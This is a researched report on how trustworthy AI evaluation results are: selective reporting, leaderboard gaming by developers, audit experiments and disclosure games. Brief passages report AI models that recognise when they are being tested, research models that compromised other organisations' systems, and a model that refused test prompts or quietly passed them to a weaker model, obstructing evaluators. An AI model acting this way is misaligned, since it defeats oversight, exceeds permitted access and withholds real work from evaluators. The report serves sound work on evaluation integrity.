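A standard deviation of 3 is plausible, though high for some tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three models in two harnesses, ten times per configuration, on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The standard deviations were mostly between 1 and 2 points, and the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models to be as predictable as possible did not remove the variation. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the weaker model's best run would average 60.3, still very slightly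 ahead.

Other tests are noisier. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can make programs run faster, the standard deviation of each agent's score across three rounds ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The leading agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 32.7, 34.6 and 40.2. It still came first in every round, and only agents with similar scores changed places. Choosing the best run is therefore mainly a problem when scores are close, which is also when developers most want to win.

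The same runs can also yield very different scores. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of the problems on a typical first attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. All three figures are legitimate, but the lowest may be the most useful to a customer who needs reliability, while a government worried about hackers who can keep trying should probably look at the highest. A pooling body therefore has to know which figure it has received.

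Selection has happened on a large scale at Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the Arena let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. Testing many versions helps a developer partly because the versions may differ in quality and it has to pick one, and partly through luck. To isolate the luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The gap is unremarkable, since the margins of error were around 20 points, but a developer free to withdraw the lower score would have gained four places without having a better model. Several of the researchers, including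 the two first authors, worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had complained to the Arena about its own treatment, but the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat.

### The developer that leaves

Missing developers can distort a pool as much as missing runs. Suppose four developers take part in a joint assessment and receive risk scores of 2, 3, 4 and 9, where higher means more dangerous. The average is 4.5. If the developer that scored 9 leaves before publication, the average falls to 3, and risk appears to have dropped by a third although no model has changed.

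The worst score, arguably the one a government should care about most, falls from 9 to 4. The median falls only from 3.5 to 3, so a body that reported medians would give a steadier picture of the typical developer but be no better at revealing the dangerous one.

If the departure is public, readers know that one of four developers is missing and can work out that the full average, on a scale from 0 to 10, lies between 2.25 and 4.75. They can also ask why the developer left, which restores some of the pressure to disclose. If the exit is silent, they can do neither. A silent exit may also start a chain of departures, since the developer with a score of 4 is now the worst in the pool and has the most to gain by leaving next. This is a practical problem, because METR has run a joint assessment with an exit rule of this kind.

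### A simulated market for evaluations

These models deal with one decision at a time. In reality, developers also change what they build in response to the tests, and customers and investors respond to the scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to explore such effects. In it, six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 monthly rounds. The strategic decisions of the developers, funders and regulator are made by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

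Each simulated developer has a level of ability in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted mix of these abilities plus noise, and the published score is the developer's best so far, so the model includes the selection problem described above. Customers' satisfaction depends on how strong the developer is in the abilities they need. The main outcome is the gap between a benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark.

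Dave and colleagues used the simulation to examine private test sets, which evaluators keep secret so that developers cannot train on the questions. Moving all 13 benchmarks from public to private shrank the gap on ten of them and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs driven by language models. When fixed rules replaced the language models, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks.

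This happens because the simulation's private questions test a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. The clinical benchmark mostly measures knowledge, but the simulated developers have invested more in reasoning because it raises scores across the benchmarks as a whole. The private version gives reasoning more weight, so scores rise even though the models are no more useful to clinicians. When the researchers kept the questions private but left the mix unchanged, the gaps no longer moved in a consistent direction.

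Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a "hypothesis generator", which seems right. They chose how far the private questions would differ from the public ones, and did not test whether any real benchmark differs in the way that causes trouble. They also defined satisfaction themselves, and when they counted only customers who care heavily about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between shrinking and widening. No real market exists in which one could hold the tests constant, change only their secrecy and observe the developers' true abilities. The simulation also leaves out developers' internal safety tests, which are a large part of what a pooling body would want. Still, it suggests that a body with its own secret questions should compare what they measure with what the public questions measure before treating the secret scores as more accurate.

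### Registering tests, naming absentees and re-running results

If unravelling fails because outsiders don't know which tests a developer ran, the natural remedy is a register. Before testing, the developer would tell the pooling body which tests it planned, how many runs it would make and which figure it would report. The developer could still withhold a result, but the body would know that one was missing. If the registered figure were the average of all runs, the developer would also gain nothing by picking out its best run.

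Several reporting standards already take steps toward preregistration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests for chemical and biological risks, requires a report to state what results would have changed its conclusion. It gives full credit only if the report also says whether the developer registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether the makers of a test published a timestamped plan before building it, including their rules for leaving tasks out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) would add the decision rule to what is registered in advance, so that a company could not decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

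*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) quotes critics who ask what registration can achieve when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. It replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying until something looks good, so registration matters more. That is a persuasive case for the need, but a developer could still run a test privately, see the result and register afterwards. The paper proposes that researchers disclose their pilot runs, which again depends on honesty. Developers also test models constantly during training, and registering every run would be impractical. It would be more realistic to register only the tests that support claims about a release. The body could also supply some of the questions after registration, so that no developer could have tried them beforehand.

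The body can prevent silent exits by naming the developers that decline or leave. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a company, describes a possible compromise in which the developer could block publication of the findings, but the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates. This would protect secrets while letting the public see that findings were withheld. Some developers might refuse to join on those terms, so the body would also need to name the developers it had invited. It should let them give reasons, too, because outsiders can't distinguish a developer that leaves over a real security problem from one that leaves over a bad score.

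Re-running a sample of results would turn some cheap talk into claims that the body can check. A single re-run proves little, because a developer that reports 64.6 when the body gets 60 may just have been lucky. Luck is a much less likely explanation if the developer's scores are consistently higher. Suppose the body re-runs ten of one developer's results once each, with the same standard deviation of 3. If the developer reported honest single runs, the average difference should be close to zero, give or take about 1.3 points. If it reported the best of ten runs each time, its scores would be 4.6 points higher than the body's on average. The body would not need to re-run everything, provided that developers could not predict which results it would choose.

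However, re-running the same test in the same harness will reproduce any bias built into the test. The body would need to spend part of its budget on different tests of the same risk, preferably run by evaluators who did not help design the first one.

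## Controlled experiments on auditors and voluntary disclosure

Theory gives us some reason to think that developers will hide bad results and that outside checks will help, but we can't use it to estimate how much. Comparing companies that accept strict auditors with companies that don't is not much better, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Experiments avoid this problem, but there are few of them and none concerns AI. The most useful one took place among factories in western India, and most of the others are games played by students.

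### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to both the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm can't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

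Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
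- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

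Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both sets of rules. Researchers can rarely observe this directly, as J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* points out. (J-PAL is a research network that Duflo co-founded.)

The old system was badly corrupted. The legal limit for dust in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings fell just under it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have bunched just under the limit too.

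Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings were within the limits, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and those 15 reported more violations where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

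Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It issued closure warnings or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

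The emissions result is less secure than the honesty result. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to about 0.11. Duflo and colleagues also designed the system they were testing, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes them promoting the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. (3ie helped fund the study.) Still, random assignment and independent measurements make it unlikely that the researchers' hopes for the system biased their findings about the auditors.

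### Which part of the package mattered

The experiment tested the whole package against the old system, so it can't show what each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, but they argue that some would fail alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If checks exist but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. And random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This argument is plausible, and a government that copied only one part couldn't count on the same results.

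There is some evidence about the individual parts of the new system. Under it, reported pollution fell during the first year as plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. The bonus is the obvious explanation, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms became more accurate at plants in the old system after the colleges had re-measured one of their clients in that system. The prospect of a check may therefore help even when the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

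Italy provides evidence on assigning auditors randomly. Duflo and colleagues wrote that the audited party hired its auditor directly in every market they knew of, but Italy had recently started to create an exception. Mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' budgets, until a 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the draw began in each town only when the current auditor's term expired, while the rest of the same austerity package took effect everywhere at once. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had already switched with towns that had not.

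Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that assigning auditors at random broke their connections with mayors and led to lasting improvements in towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments. The effect was largest where the risk of capture had been highest. Random assignment therefore seems to help by itself, although these results concern towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the auditors' reports. The effect also grew with auditors' expertise, which Vannutelli says suggests a possible trade-off between removing bias and keeping well-informed auditors.

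### Laboratory games about disclosure

A pooling body would also receive results straight from developers, without an auditor. Economists study this situation with a simple game. A sender privately learns a number and can reveal it or stay silent, but cannot lie. A receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is high, and the receiver earns more when it is accurate. If unravelling were complete, nearly every sender would reveal the number.

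Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, so they had good reason to withhold bad numbers. Officials would probably learn slowly from experience, because a developer that withholds a bad result rarely reveals it later.

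In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) replicated the basic finding and also let the sender choose which evidence to show, which makes the game much more like a system card. They recruited 414 students, who played 30 rounds each. A computer drew balls marked A, B, C or D from either a red urn, where 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, or a yellow urn with those proportions reversed. The sender saw the colour of the urn and all the balls drawn, then showed some of them to the receiver, who estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, whatever the urn's actual colour.

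When senders had one ball and could show or hide it, they showed it 66% of the time. Theory predicted at least 78%, even if every sender with a D hid it. When they had ten or 50 balls and could show one or three, they almost always showed as many as the rules allowed, but picked the best ones. On a scale from 1 for a D to 4 for an A, the average ball drawn was worth 2.5. Senders who could show one ball out of ten showed balls worth 3.6 on average.

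Receivers allowed for the sender's choice of which ball to show, but not enough. If the sender has drawn only one ball and it is an A, the probability that the urn is red is 82%, which was also the receivers' average estimate. An A picked from 50 balls is almost no evidence, because even the yellow urn will nearly always produce an A in 50 draws. If senders always showed their best ball, the estimate should then have been close to 50%, but receivers said 64%. Some senders did not show their best ball, which justified a slightly higher estimate. Given how senders actually behaved, receivers corrected for the choice from 50 balls by only about two-thirds as much as they should have.

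In the version with 50 balls and three to show, 17% of senders refused to mislead, regularly holding back their best balls when the urn was yellow. They earned about 51 points per round, compared with 65 for senders who always chose the most flattering evidence. It would be unwise to expect the same restraint from a company with billions of dollars at stake.

This experiment is relevant to reporting rules because developers required by law to report three safety results would probably comply, but each would choose its best three. Farina and colleagues likewise conclude that mandatory disclosure achieves little when senders have plenty of evidence to choose from. This strengthens the case for registering tests in advance or letting the body choose them. Officials may be misled more easily than the students in the experiment, because receivers there always knew how many balls the sender had,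 while officials usually don't know how many tests a developer ran for a system card.

Several other experiments have looked for conditions that make disclosure work better. In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) tried adding a realistic context or letting people consult each other, but receivers remained about as naive. A committee of officials may therefore be no more sceptical than one official. Competition between senders increases disclosure but does not make receivers more suspicious of silence.

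The most encouraging result comes from Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), who found almost full disclosure when disclosing cost little and senders effectively decided one after another. Under these conditions, each sender has to guess less about what the others will do. A pooling body could imitate this by keeping its forms short and publishing each developer's results as they arrive, so that the remaining developers see that fewer and fewer companies have yet to disclose.

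However, publishing other information can backfire. In an experiment reported in *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026), receivers also saw a public signal related to the sender's secret. When the signal was favourable, receivers thought better of silent senders, so senders disclosed less. Receivers sometimes ended up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was accurate enough to change receivers' minds but too noisy to replace what the sender was hiding. Many public AI leaderboards are plausibly this accurate. A developer with a good leaderboard score could keep quiet about a worrying internal test, and officials might judge its silence less harshly.

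### How much of this carries over to AI

The laboratory findings probably carry over fairly well because they concern how people interpret missing information. Officials have more expertise and time than students, but they face companies that are much better at presenting evidence. The Gujarat reform is harder to copy because it relied on conditions that AI evaluation mostly lacks.

Plants in Gujarat influenced auditors through the fees they paid, so paying auditors from a central fund removed much of the pressure. AI evaluators, including METR, often depend on developers more for access to models than for fees. A central fund of the kind proposed for an American clearinghouse would help evaluators that depend on fees, but it would not stop a developer from giving a strict evaluator less time or a weaker version of the model.

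Developers can also refuse access. A plant in Gujarat that did not submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Even so, roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year. Some had closed or said they were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were staying out. A voluntary AI body should expect at least as much trouble with developers staying out. Because the plants that cleaned up were the ones facing serious penalties, more honest evaluations might not change developers' behaviour unless a regulator, insurer or large customer acts on them.

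A small pool of evaluators also causes problems for random assignment. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms in each year of the experiment, whereas only a few organisations can test a frontier model for, say, biological risks. If three evaluators are qualified and one has a conflict of interest, random assignment can only choose between the other two, and the one chosen will probably be assigned to the same developer again soon. Adding less specialised evaluators to the list would make the assignment more random, but the Italian results suggest that expertise matters too. Duflo and colleagues recommend assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to understand a client, which seems sensible for AI.

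Repeating the experiment with half a dozen developers would also not give a clear answer. A pooling body could instead randomly assign each test to either an evaluator the developer chose or one the body chose, then re-run both sets. That would at least show whether evaluators chosen by developers report more flattering scores.

Repeat checks are the easiest part to adopt, but only for some tests. Two laboratories that measure dust in the same chimney should get similar results, and so should two evaluators who run Terminal-Bench on the same model with the same harness, apart from random variation. But there is no standard unit for measuring how responsibly a model handled a question about drug doses. If evaluators earned a bonus for matching the checker's judgments on such questions, they might learn to share the checker's views.

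Plants knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters on the day, so an unannounced visit could catch them operating normally. But an AI model that recognises a test the first time will probably recognise it on a re-run. To get closer to a surprise visit, the body would have to look at how the model behaves in ordinary use, which requires records that only the developer has.

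## What studies of published AI results show about conflicts of interest

A laboratory game in which students hide unflattering evidence doesn't show how much AI companies hide, so researchers have studied what developers publish. They can count the results, trace who produced them and repeat some of the tests, but they can't see what a company decided to leave out.

### Who runs the tests and who funds them

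*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outside. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped to assess.

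The money came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. Some evaluators would share a funder by chance. If ten evaluators each had one funder drawn at random from a list of 20, some funder would almost certainly back at least two of them, but the probability that any funder would back five or more is only about one in 800.

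That test is fairly easy to pass, because funding is rarely random in any field. Large foundations make more grants than small ones, and they choose subjects they care about. The result suggests that separate evaluators may depend on the same funders, which matters when a pooling body decides whether to treat their findings as independent. It doesn't show that funding changed any finding, and the map includes only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose.

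The developers' share of the evidence depends heavily on the type of test. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study evaluation practice, keeps a database of about 135,000 published results, and only 8% of them come from the model's own developer. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, whereas the tests in a system card often require access before release. Officials who want to know about dangerous capabilities will mostly be reading system card results.

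Outside testing is also uncommon in reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 such reports and found a third-party evaluation in eight. Developers had re-run rival models under a single set-up in only eight reports, and had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports in 22. The developers were about to release these models publicly, so secrecy is presumably not why most of the reports lacked outside testing.

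### What developers leave out

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluations of seven topics on which a company might prefer to say little: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The 2026 version of the study covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. Annotators scored each on a scale from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand what the evaluators had done.

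Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. These averages probably exaggerate the difference, because Reuel and colleagues found the third-party papers by searching for work on these seven topics. Few of those papers could score zero, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every topic it omitted. The scale also measures how fully a report describes a test, so a bad test can still score high.

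The declines in reporting over time are harder to explain away. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting on environmental costs averaged 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later. Different companies were releasing models by then, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies, which had already shown that they could produce the figures.

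In ten interviews with people at AI developers, one interviewee said evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies omit environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, though ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are.

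Commercial interest is unlikely to be the only cause, because companies and nonprofit developers both averaged 0.56 for the reports they released with their models, and government developers averaged 0.36. Interviewees also blamed a shortage of staff and good methods. The paper discloses that some of Reuel's co-authors had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

Outsiders can't fill some gaps in developers' reporting, because only the developer can say with authority where its training data came from, what the model cost, what infrastructure it used, or how many people labelled data and in which countries. Only 8% of developers' release reports covered data and moderation labour at all, and third parties had published almost nothing on it. Even developers may lack some of the facts. One interviewee said some computing suppliers won't reveal a data centre's zip code, which makes it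 hard to estimate its environmental impact.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 developers' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria scored from 0% to 100%. Scores for what the companies promised on the transparency of evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, with commitments that included publishing summaries and notifying a relevant authority if a model needed stronger protections. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it only aimed to inform governments in certain serious cases and did not commit to publishing results.

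All 12 companies scored 0% on a narrower criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company might allow this without promising it, and companies don't always do what they promise. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. The ratings also involve judgment, and they predate a revision of Anthropic's framework in February 2026. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of one company it rated, G42, which came third overall. G42 also scored zero on independent reporting, so that relationship doesn't seem to have affected this finding.

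### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Evidence of selective reporting is usually indirect, because outsiders can't see the withheld results. Chatbot Arena was an exception, since private versions of models appeared there anonymously and researchers could collect their answers. Singh and colleagues did this from January to March 2025 and counted each developer's versions. They found 27 from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rose to 43 when the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks was included.

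The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They also entered two different versions of one of Cohere's models in the live Arena. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. The margins of error overlapped, so some of that gap may have been luck.

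Arena's *Our response* objects that the simulation proves little because the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. It adds that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use it. According to Arena, Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

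The operator is defending its own product, but it's right about the simulation and about luck. If a version wins a private test by chance, fresh votes will gradually pull its score back down, but they won't remove the benefit of having picked the version voters like best. The Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model.

That defence works only if the public gets the version that won. In April 2025 the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). Willison also criticised the Arena's first reply to Singh and colleagues for skipping over the possibility of companies submitting dozens of models and quietly withdrawing all but the best.

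The Arena promised some changes. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. By September 2025, LMArena was also publicly logging changes to its methods. But its initial plans didn't include a ban on withdrawing scores, which was the researchers' first demand.

Private testing may also give developers useful training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena replies that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. That seems a fair caution about the size of the gain, but developers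 still have a reason to want the data.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many undisclosed versions a developer could have tried before luck became a plausible explanation for its published lead. This can help officials judge how much to discount a leaderboard when they don't know how many versions the developer tried. The number depends on how similar the versions are. Near-identical versions tend to get the same questions right, so trying many of them adds few chances of a lucky score. In the scenarios Yang and Chen considered, trying 27 related versions gave as much opportunity for luck as trying five to 19 unrelated ones.

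They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions, and checked 394 claims that one model was better than a close neighbour in the ranking. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one version. Selective reporting could therefore undermine only the other three. The third-placed model's lead would no longer be significant if its developer had privately tried three versions. The first-placed model's lead depended on how similar any hidden versions were, which outsiders can't find out.

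### What happens when outsiders re-run the tests

Published scores appear much more reliable when outsiders repeat the same test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers. None of the developers' scores differed significantly from Epoch's, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare.

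Seven of the eight scores came from the developers. For the eighth, Mistral Large, Epoch used another tester's result that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven developer scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points in the developers' favour. The largest was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight, so this is at most a hint of exaggeration. Epoch's test might also miss a small bias, because it compared each model separately and its margins of error of two to three points probably include uncertainty about the choice of questions, which affects both scores alike.

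A larger comparison found an even smaller gap. *How We Built This* describes a project that matched developers' scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark, using data up to March 2026. The developers' scores were about 0.2 percentage points higher on average. However, only 15 benchmarks had enough matched scores, and the project used a language model to decide which entries referred to the same system. The project's own audit found 27 methodological problems. An average near zero could also hide large differences in both directions. In EvalEval's database, 21% of comparisons between results from different parties count as divergent.

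Developers' results and independent results can differ much more in individual cases. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that an independent test produced a lower score, and that OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound. OpenAI had said at the time that it used aggressive computing settings, so the gap came more from choosing favourable conditions than from inventing a number.

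The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed that a developer can choose among several scores for the same test. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, the score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the published version. The test's makers obtained 99.9% with an especially powerful harness but 63% with their standard one. An outsider could therefore have confirmed or contradicted OpenAI's claim, depending on the harness.

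OpenAI told Forlini that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. Some of the changes helped its rivals. For example, OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test by between one and two points. OpenAI also said in the announcement that its scores were the maximum at any level of effort.

The close agreement on GPQA Diamond is good evidence that developers seldom falsify results that others can easily check. It is much weaker evidence about private safety tests, because a company that invents a GPQA score can expect somebody to catch it within days, while nobody else can re-run a test whose questions, harness and model are all secret. Re-running a public test also can't reveal whether the developer trained the model on the questions, since that would inflate both scores.

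### Four conflicts of interest

The best documented conflict of interest is the developer's interest in looking good. Researchers have counted the model versions that developers tested privately on leaderboards and measured declines in reporting, and a few employees have described the motive. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that the company "fudged" its Llama 4 results, according to Forlini, although Meta had denied reports of this in 2025. No one has measured how many bad safety results developers obtained and withheld.

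Payments to evaluators are easier to document than their effects. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists OpenAI as a client for the development of FrontierMath, and Google DeepMind as a client for model evaluations. The funding map confirms that developers fund some of the evaluators in their system cards, but METR takes no payment from frontier companies, so Kalkar and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that these companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations. None of these studies compares paid and unpaid evaluators on the same model, the way researchers have compared drug trials by sponsor. The claim that payment makes AI evaluators more lenient is therefore an inference, supported mainly by evidence from other industries.

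Funders other than developers also have an interest in the outcome. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for evaluations. Those groups are in effect campaigning for work that would go to organisations with the same backers. Leicht argues this without counting cases, but the concentration in the funding map makes the argument more plausible.

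Evaluators who take no money from developers may still depend on them for access. Limits on this access are well documented. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. On one programming benchmark, it passed every prompt to a weaker model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. Some evaluators may soften their reports to keep the access they have, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

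There is least evidence about conflicts of interest among staff who move between developers and evaluators. An evaluator who hopes for a job at an AI company might go easy on it, and a former employee might still own its shares or share its assumptions. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. None of the studies described here counts such moves or tests whether they affect findings, but a pooling body could begin to do so using public career histories. It would need to be careful about restricting these moves, because former employees often know which questions to ask.

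### The case for trusting developers' own results

Developers know their systems best. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* suggests that, in the period of greatest risk, outsiders should probably generate only a small part of the relevant facts and the company should report the rest. Outsiders would then spend more of their time judging whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* also weighs companies' conflicts of interest against the information and skill that evaluations require. The findings of Reuel and colleagues support this view for training data, labour and energy use, where outsiders can do little without the company's records.

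The weakness of the argument is that a company can leave important facts out of its reasoning, so a pooling body would still need registered tests and spot checks. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, accepts that outside assessment can help confirm safety claims in appropriate contexts.

Developers also publish results that seem to count against them. Anthropic has reported that its 5.2 models were unusually likely to suspect they were being tested, and three companies have disclosed that research models compromised other organisations' systems.

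However, Leicht argues that some alarming results, such as evidence of dangerous hacking or planning ability, can help a developer by suggesting that its model is powerful. Publishing a bad result with no such benefit, such as a high rate of invented facts, is a better sign of candour. OpenAI first reported a rate of 4.2% for Astra, changed it to 2%, and later restored the 4.2% figure. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card omitted the number of items in the test. The difference between the two rates would be only four or five answers on a test of 200 items, but 220 on a test of 10,000.

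## Whether results from different tests can be combined

Even if developers published every score, a pooling body couldn't compare them directly, because developers often run the same test in different ways and many models have no tests in common. AI researchers have borrowed item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It can correct for differences in difficulty between tests, but it can't detect that one developer gave its model better tools.

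### One test, several measurements

Developers have run SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in quite different ways under the same name. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the test, compares how three developers ran it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used 489 of the problems and gave the model three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it used all 500, removed the planning tool and switched reasoning off. It averaged five runs for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 with reasoning back on, and five for Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI used 477 problems and averaged four runs, while Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3 and seems to have used the full set.

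Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* attributes OpenAI's omission of 23 of the 500 problems to trouble with infrastructure. Even an innocent omission can change the score, depending on which problems are missing. A model that solves 80% of the other 477 could score anywhere from 76% to 81% on all 500.

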